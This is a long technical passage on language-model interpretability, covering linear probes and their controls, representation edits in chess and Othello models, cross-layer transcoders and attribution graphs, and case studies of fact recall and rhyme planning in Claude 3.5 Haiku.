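Games have small worlds with known rules. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked instead for a map of the real world in Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained on ordinary text. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and used the same method to predict dates for historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

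For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. It explained 86% for the United States but only 36% for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better. For dates, the linear probe explained between 75% and 89%.

A model without any map could also have produced the result for the world. Suppose that it has a separate feature for each country, with s_c equal to 1 if a place is in country c and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then compute

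latitude = Σ_c φ_c s_c

where φ_c is the latitude of the country's centre. This probe puts every French town in the middle of France, which is accurate enough for a good score worldwide. But the model contains only a list of countries, and the probe has learned where they are from its training labels.

Testing on new towns will not reveal this, because the probe has seen other towns in the same countries. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one whole country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. Leaving out a country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates.

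They interpret this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that broader regional features could have the same effect. For example, a feature for the Mediterranean would help a probe place Italy even if its training data included no Italian towns.

The control gives quite different results on the other datasets. Leaving out a whole borough raised the error for New York City from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to random and gives little support to the idea of a city map. Leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. The evidence for a continuous representation is therefore stronger for time than for space, although the world map scored highest on the ordinary test.

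Another control limits how much the probe can memorise. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 weights per coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark reduced that number by keeping only the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. With few components, the probe put places roughly in the right order, but it needed many more to get the coordinates right. This fits their view that the model has a map in its own units.

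### When the text contains the answer

A probe can also succeed by detecting a word. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.2-3B with sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 object names and six spatial relations. They trained a probe to identify the relation from activations near the end of the sentence. Its accuracy was 1.00 at all three reported layers.

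The study kept some objects out of the training set but used the same relation phrases in training and testing. Each of the six labels corresponds to exactly one of the six phrases, so the probe only has to detect which phrase the sentence contained. A simple function of the input could do the same, so the result does not meet the earlier condition for a learned world model. The study also reports no untrained baseline, which would show how much the model adds.

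A useful control would replace the spatial phrases with six others, such as "older than" and "cheaper than". If the probe did just as well, its accuracy would not be evidence that the model represents space. A harder test would make the model infer the relation. For example, a sentence could state that the cup is above the plate and the plate is above the book, and the probe would have to predict where the cup is relative to the book.

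Tehenan and colleagues' better evidence is geometric. If the model represents space, the vector for "above and to the right" should point in about the same direction as the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The angle between the two was only 7 degrees after projection onto a few principal components, compared with 67 degrees in the full activation space. So the activations contain a small subspace with a spatial arrangement, but this arrangement describes the full vectors poorly.

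### When the output already separates the cases

Even if the input does not contain the answer, a probe may only be detecting the probability the model assigns to a sentence. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered this possibility in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, a study of event plausibility. They used four categories, which they illustrate with ways to chill a drink: with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) and with yesterday (inconceivable).

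For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the model's activations at the full stop of matching sentences. The impossible events in these sentences broke physical laws, as in "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer." They then tested the directions on three other datasets. A direction that responded only to violations of physical laws should fail on these datasets, which included biological impossibilities and sentences in which a lifeless thing acts like a person.

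The sentences used to find the directions came from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which found that language models assign lower average probabilities at each step from probable to inconceivable. An internal direction might therefore just track sentence probability. Lepori and colleagues compared their difference-in-means directions with sentence probability, principal components and random directions. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, their directions matched or beat all three. Results were mixed in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at distinguishing probable from inconceivable sentences.

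The most informative pairs are those in which probability and plausibility conflict. For example, a traveller could fund scientific research and a microscope could not, although "microscope" fits the topic better. Sentence probability was systematically wrong on such pairs, while the difference-in-means directions distinguished them reliably. Principal components also did well on these pairs, but not on pairs that contain the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Only the difference-in-means directions did well on both kinds of pair.

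The directions also tracked human uncertainty. Lepori and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the share of people who would call an event possible. In one example, 5% of people said that cleaning a cloud was possible. The regression predicted 9% from the directions and 57% from sentence probability. This makes it more likely that the directions carry information about events and not just about wording, though human judgments of plausibility are only a rough guide to what can happen.

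### Checking that the model uses the information

Improving a probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Testing this requires editing the representation, and the edits need their own controls.

Karvonen's chess experiment measured both the intended effect of an edit and the damage it did. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this share to 92.0%.

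The edit also made the network's representation of other pieces less distinct. The share of moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because the edit worked. If the network no longer represents a pawn on C2, it may move its queen there, which is legal only if the pawn is gone.

Karvonen also computed a skill direction as the difference in mean activations between 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and a second from the probe's weights. In normal games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, adding a skill direction raised the network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9%. But in games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that random openings look like weak play, so the network predicts weak moves until the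 edit raises its estimate of the players' skill.

Gurnee and Tegmark's edits were narrower than their probes, because each edit changed a single neuron. They chose neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model whose weights lined up with the probe's directions. Fixing one such neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written. Setting a space neuron to zero made the model much worse at predicting "Europe" at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna. The model evidently uses these neurons, but a neuron that helps to produce the word "Europe" need not be part of a map that represents distances. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the map itself when they shifted the coordinates of cities.

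An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Tehenan and colleagues added a spatial direction to the activations, asked the model where the object was, and counted the edit as a success if the model named that direction. The edit succeeded in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it has several tokens, but "to the left of" also has several words and worked every time, while the single word "behind" almost always failed.

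More importantly, a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would pass their test without changing anything in a spatial model. A better test would look for consequences that don't repeat the word. If the edit puts the cup above the table, the language model should also say that the table is below the cup and that a falling cup might land on it. The Othello edits meet this standard because the experimenters change the owner of one disc and look for changes in the legal moves on other squares.

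Lepori and colleagues call their edits preliminary. They added the directions to two models while the models completed 30 sentence openings. With the "impossible" direction, Gemma-2-2B completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "new song" and "video game". With the "inconceivable" direction, Llama-3.2-3B completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club", which are all conceivable. On average, the completions became more surprising in the expected order, but the edited models were compared only with unedited ones. Any large disturbance might produce stranger text, so the experiment also needed a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

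### What a probe leaves out

Even when a representation passes all these controls, the probe and the edit don't show how the network computed the board state or which later components use it to produce a move.

Layer-by-layer probe scores give only a rough idea of how a network computes the board. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess network, probes recovered the board most accurately at layer 6, but in the 16-layer network they did not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. The scores don't show why the deeper network takes twice as many layers. It may use a different method or spread the same one over more layers.

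Nanda and colleagues traced one part of the computation by hand. A square in Othello is empty until someone plays there, so the network only needs to pass on which moves have occurred. They took the vector for each move, passed it through the weights of the first attention layer, and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% just before this layer to 98.9% just after it, so the layer does almost all of this computation.

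The colours are harder to explain. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to "my" moves or only to "your" moves, and a direction that represents the discs captured on the current turn. But the network cannot work out the board within a single prediction by applying each move's captures in sequence, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. The probes found useful pieces of the computation but did not show how they fit together.

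Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the board is not always an intermediate step. This became more common towards the end of the game. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network has several ways to find a move, some of which need only a few squares. Later researchers have gone further and described Othello-GPT as a collection of many local rules.

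A board probe gives the same reading whichever route produced the move. To tell the routes apart, a researcher has to trace which components write to the representation and which read from it. Doing this by hand for each direction is slow, even in an eight-layer network.

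## Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that automates much of this tracing. It builds an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. The graph is a network of nodes and weighted edges that runs from the tokens of the prompt, through features active inside the model, to the prediction. They applied the method to the 18-layer model from the acronym example and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already worked out the core calculation on smaller models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

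A probe can only find a quantity that researchers have thought to look for. They don't have to guess in advance what features an attribution graph will contain, because a separate network learns the features without labels, but they still have to work out what each feature responds to.

### Training a transcoder

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing. Researchers could already split activations into readable features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce a model's activations using only a few active features at a time. But suppose a feature just before an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames and helps activate another feature just after the layer. To connect the two, a researcher has to follow the signal through thousands of neurons, and the result holds only for the text being studied. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the researcher still would not know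 whether English surnames also activate the later feature.

A transcoder imitates the whole layer instead. It takes the same input x as the MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature responds to the direction of its encoder vector, which is its row in W_enc. When active, it adds its decoder vector, which is its column in W_dec, to the residual stream. The features far outnumber the stream's dimensions, but a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero for any given token.

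Dunefsky and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, and yₗ is the output of the real MLP there, the transcoder computes

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = Σ over k ≤ l of D(k→l) aₖ

where Eₗ holds the encoder vectors of layer l and D(k→l) holds the decoder vectors with which features from layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

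Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dₗᵢ‖ aₗᵢ)

The first term is the error in reproducing the MLP outputs. The second is the sparsity penalty, where dₗᵢ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer l. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents training from shrinking the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector huge.

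Some features may never respond to anything. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a third loss term to penalise these dead features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

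### Making the replacement model local

A replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of the original model's MLP layers. It runs like the original, but each reconstruction is slightly wrong, and the errors compound from layer to layer. Even the best replacement for the 18-layer model matches the original's top prediction on only about half of a set of test prompts.

For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can remove the discrepancy. They run the original model and record three things:

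- the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, at every layer and position
- the attention weights of every head
- the numbers by which the model divides the stream to normalise its size before a layer reads it

Researchers add the recorded differences back in as constant error terms and freeze the attention weights and the divisors at their recorded values. This produces a local replacement model, whose activations and logits exactly match the original model's on that prompt.

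The construction guarantees this match, so the match does not show that the features are good. If every feature were dead, the error terms would carry the whole MLP output, and the logits would still be exact. The match also holds only for the recorded run. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

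### Why the edges add up

The graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. A feature active on three tokens gets three nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the transcoder doesn't explain them.

The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

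The virtual weight is the change in the target's input when the source's activation rises by one. In the simplest case, both features are at the same position and attention plays no part. The source writes its decoder vectors to the layers between the two features, and the target takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e(t), so

w(s→t) = (Σ over l of d(s→l)) · e(t)

where l runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. Attention heads add further routes. A head that moves information from one position to another multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight, which is now also fixed. Each route is therefore a linear transformation, and adding up all the routes from layer l to the target gives a single matrix J(l→t). The general formula is

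w(s→t) = Σ over l of d(s→l)ᵀ J(l→t) e(t)

The incoming edges add up because the residual stream is itself a sum. If the stream that reaches the target is x = c₁ + c₂ + …, with one contribution from each earlier node, then the target's input before its threshold, called its preactivation, is

h(t) = e(t) · x = e(t) · c₁ + e(t) · c₂ + … = Σ over s of A(s→t)

In the original model, the MLP neurons, the softmax in the attention heads and the normalisation would each prevent a feature's preactivation from being a linear sum of its inputs. The transcoder and its error terms replace the neurons, and freezing turns the softmax and normalisation into constants. The step from preactivation to activation is still nonlinear, because it applies the feature's threshold.

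Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a single backward pass from a target gives the exact edges from every earlier node, whereas switching off each feature in turn would take one run of the model per feature. The computation needed for the backward passes grows with the number of targets, and the software can save time by starting from the output and tracing the most influential features first.

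The virtual weights alone don't reliably show how features interact across the whole model. Millions of features share one stream, so many pairs have a large weight only because their directions happen to overlap. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of features from the 18-layer model against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. An attribution graph avoids this problem because a source with zero activation contributes nothing, but each graph covers only one prompt.

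### A small example

The graph below is an illustration for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", whose answer is "Austin". Researchers have traced this prompt in real models, but this graph has invented numbers and very few nodes.

A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4. Its virtual weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to that feature's input. An error node adds 0.3, bringing the total to 2.3. This exceeds the "Texas" feature's threshold of 1, so the feature activates with a value of 2.3.

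A "say Austin" feature has three incoming edges. It gets 2.3 from "Texas" (2.3 × 1.0), 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.8 from "Dallas" (4 × 0.2), for a total of 4.3. "Dallas" affects "say Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

Changing the activations shows how much depends on each route. Here "say a capital" and the error stay fixed throughout.

| Change | Input to "Texas" | Activation of "Texas" | Input to "say Austin" |
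|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4.3 |
| "Dallas" halved to 2 | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.9 |
| "Dallas" set to 0 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 + 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 |
| "Dallas" set to 0, "Texas" held at 2.3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 + 1.2 + 0 = 3.5 |

Setting "Dallas" to zero removes 3.1 of the 4.3. The last row isolates the direct route, which contributes 0.8, so the other 2.3 comes through "Texas".

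Removing "Dallas" leaves 1.2, slightly less than the 1.5 we would calculate from the edges alone. "Texas" passes on 2.3, of which 2.0 comes from "Dallas" and 0.3 from the error node. "Dallas" also contributes 0.8 directly, so its total contribution according to the edges is 2.8. But removing "Dallas" puts "Texas" below its threshold, so the error node's 0.3 is lost as well. Halving "Dallas" keeps "Texas" above its threshold, and the loss is then 1.4, exactly half of 2.8. So edges describe a feature's input exactly on the recorded run, but they predict the effects of a change only as long as no feature crosses its threshold.

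### Pruning the graph

Real graphs are far bigger than this one. A short prompt can produce millions of edges because each token has around a hundred active features, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

To measure influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Multiplying the rescaled edges along a path gives the strength of that path. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over all paths is

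B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on. In the example, with "say Austin" as the output, the direct path from "Dallas" has a strength of 0.8 / 4.3 = 0.19. The path through "Texas" has (2.0 / 2.3) × (2.3 / 4.3) = 0.47. The influence of "Dallas" is the sum of the two, about 0.65.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps just enough of the top ones to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a threshold of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

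The threshold can change how the graph explains the model's output. In the example, "Dallas" has 42% of the total influence, "Texas" 35%, "say a capital" 18% and the error node 5%. The default threshold would keep "Dallas" and "Texas" but delete "say a capital", so the graph would no longer show why the model outputs "Austin" rather than another city in Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues tried several thresholds on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". They scored each graph for completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

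| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

They call their thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. Raising the threshold and checking whether the explanation still holds is a sensible precaution. Because the method takes absolute values, two large inputs of opposite sign both count as influential, even if they cancel out.

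### Grouping nodes by hand

A researcher labels a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active and looking at the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. Labeling is easiest in the early and late layers, because early features often respond to particular words and late ones often promote particular words. Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

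Several features often play the same role on a given prompt. In the acronym example, three features that respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts and capitalisations are active on that word. Only its first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such nodes into a supernode. The grouped graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to supernodes for saying each word's first letter in the right place, and from there to "say DAG".

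Grouping requires judgment, and it can hide features that don't clearly fit their group. For example, a supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. In the graphs for two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed where it was active. The feature actually detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They found the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, but no one can test a feature labelled "Texas" on every possible input.

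### Choosing the transcoder and the output

Cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than per-layer ones. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information or later additions will drown it out. A per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each round of amplification. Ameisen and colleagues built both kinds of graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph has all its Copenhagen features in layer 1. The average path from input to output had 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph. A missing feature is also less likely to break a shorter path.

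The shorter cross-layer graph can be less accurate, because it hides the intermediate steps if the original model really does work through seven layers. In a model with L layers, cross-layer transcoders also have about L/2 times as many decoder weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues nevertheless found that cross-layer transcoders did as well or better for the same training compute, because they needed fewer features. The cross-layer version seems the better choice for claims about which concepts a model uses, but it would be wise to build both graphs for claims about the order or number of steps.

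A dictionary with more features leaves less of the computation in the error nodes, although the gains diminish as it grows. Its features also become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The larger the transcoder, the fewer prompts each feature covered. Narrow features make it harder to see that two prompts use the same mechanism, because each prompt may activate a different set of them.

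The researcher must also choose which output to explain. By default, the library that Hanna and colleagues built traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if these already cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, which often suits a specific question better. In the Dallas example, "Texas" and "say a capital" both help to produce "Austin". Comparing "Austin" with "Sacramento" should bring out "Texas", because both cities are capitals, so the effect of the "say a capital" feature largely cancels. Comparing "Austin" with "Houston", which is also in Texas, should bring out "say a capital".

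### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head carried from an earlier token to a later one, but not why the head attended to the earlier token. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mostly affects where the heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

Sometimes the graph omits the step that best explains the model's answer. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it selected that word to copy. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified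 1945 as correct.

Inactive features are also missing from the graph. If the "Texas" feature had received only 0.3 and stayed inactive, it would have no node, even if its inactivity explained why the model gave a different answer. Ameisen and colleagues can add such features, but only if they already suspect which ones matter. One way to find candidates is to compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active in only one.

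Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill the gap in attention. The query and key behind a head's score are both linear functions of the stream. If x is the stream at the current position and y the stream at an earlier one, the score is xᵀ W_QK y, up to a constant scaling factor, where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing both streams as sums of features, x = Σ aᵢuᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ, gives

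score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ)

plus similar terms for biases and errors. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With a hundred active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs for every head, but Kamath and colleagues found that the largest terms were often interpretable.

They also needed to know which heads carried each edge. With transcoders this is impractical, because an edge can span many layers. Between two features ten layers apart, in a model with 16 heads per layer, a signal could take about two trillion combinations of heads and skipped layers. So Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each head's share of an edge is then

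aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) × attention weight

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their vectors, and O_h V_h is the transformation that head h applies to what it carries. The price is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, which was the reason for using transcoders in the first place. These edges may therefore hold only for the exact prompt.

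For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the analysis found two steps. At the first mention, attention heads carry information from "Aunt" to the next token, marking "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", changing only the information that determined where a set of important heads attended. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

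In the multiple-choice question, the relevant attention heads attended to the option where "correct answer" features were active. Weakening these features on option B and injecting them into A or C changed the model's answer. This does not fully explain how the model chose its answer, because error nodes largely hid how the "correct answer" features arose.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to find a mechanism they had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is a certain colour, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they clash. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. On the prompt with "yellow", they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".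 A correct answer about a banana's colour is therefore weak evidence that the model retrieved the colour as a separate step.

Explaining a position's score does not fully explain where a head attends, because attention also depends on the scores of the other positions. A position with a score of 5 gets nearly all the attention if every other score is near zero, but less than 5% if another position scores 8. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also name each head for what it does on a single prompt, and it may do something else in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for investigating individual heads.

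Other researchers are trying different ways to break attention down. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. The research group OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers with sparse units, which appear as separate nodes in the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

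### Open tools and their cost

Most users do not have to write this software themselves. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, and an interface on Neuronpedia where users can build graphs in a web browser. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the original work.

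Hanna and colleagues report that, as of November 2025, the library's browser version handled two open models, Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (4 billion). The library could run Gemma-2 on Google's free Colab service or on a graphics card with 15 GB of memory. Larger models needed up to 40 GB, and the largest they tested had 14 billion parameters. Transcoders are often much larger than the models they imitate, so the library keeps most of the transcoder on disk.

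The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders depends partly on which are available for the model being studied. Hanna and colleagues list per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but list cross-layer transcoders only for Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion.

Training a new cross-layer transcoder takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 (2B) takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a training library and used it to train a transcoder with about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s,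 or 136 processor hours. The recorded activations alone would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4. Their graphs still treat attention as fixed.

Outsiders can't use these tools to trace a closed model, because the method needs the model's weights and activations. Reading the graphs is also still slow. Hanna and colleagues write that labelling features and building supernodes is highly manual, and that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts to explain how a model does a whole task.

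## Reading facts, plans and quantities from attribution graphs

The best-known attribution graphs come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls facts, writes rhymes and decides whether to answer a question. In each case, they then changed groups of features in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the graph. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. These cases show that a mechanism can occur in a language model, but not how common it is.

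### The state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. It may work out the state first, or it may have memorised a link between the two cities.

The real graph for this prompt has the same main parts as the invented one in the previous section, but each part is a group of features. It too has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that skips the Texas step.

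Lindsey and colleagues then set one group of features at a time to −2 times its normal activation. With "Dallas" inhibited this way, the Texas features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). With "say a capital" inhibited, the model gave completions that are not capitals, such as "Texas".

They also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", found the California features in its graph, and substituted them for the Texas features when running the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with other places, but for those outside the United States they had to activate the substituted features more strongly.

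| Features put in place of Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are better evidence than the suppressions. If the model had only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no intermediate step at which to insert California. The model evidently has a step that takes a state and returns its capital, even when the state did not come from the prompt. The stronger pushes suggest this step works best for US states, although a feature at eight times its normal strength may also affect the model in ways that never occur in ordinary use.

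The experiments do not measure how much of the original answer came through the Texas features. A feature's activation is never negative in a normal run, so setting them to −2 times their original value does more than remove them. It may also cancel support for "Austin" that arrived by the direct route.

These results also don't show that the model has a map of Texas. The Texas group is a collection of features with narrower meanings, including one that responds to law and government in the state. On this prompt, the group represents which state the question is about, and the model uses it to select a capital. The model could do the same with an arbitrary label attached to a list of facts. Evidence for a map would have to involve distances or directions, which none of these prompts ask about.

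Five swaps on one prompt are also a small sample. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested swaps between all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states in Gemma-2-2B, using a program that grouped the features by their responses to a few related prompts. The swap produced the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. Success varied widely between kinds of fact. The rate was 77.8% for the author of the book in which a character appears, 41.7% for the founder of the company that makes a product, and 18.9% for the first name of a painting's artist.

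These rates overstate the evidence for an intermediate step. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the comparison with them is fair. But some combinations include features for the answer, and amplifying "say Sacramento" can make the model output "Sacramento" whether or not it has a California step.

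### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the rhyming couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised, choosing the last word only when it reached the end of the line.

The attribution graph for the word "rabbit" shows important features on the newline token between the two lines, before the model has written any of the second line. The word "it" activates features for its rhyme sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then make the model more likely to output "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

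Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made "habit" the most likely last word, with a probability of 95%, even though the rest of the line stayed the same. Replacing the rhyme sound with an "ee" sound made "chimpanzee" the most likely ending. In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, at each position in the text in turn. The probability of "green" rose only when they made the edit at the newline.

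The features also affect the words in between. In the graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

The features at the newline seem to represent candidates rather than a settled choice. Of 500 lines sampled without any edit, 22% ended in "rabbit", while "habit" and "it" each accounted for 34%. The edits could override the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme.

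The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan.

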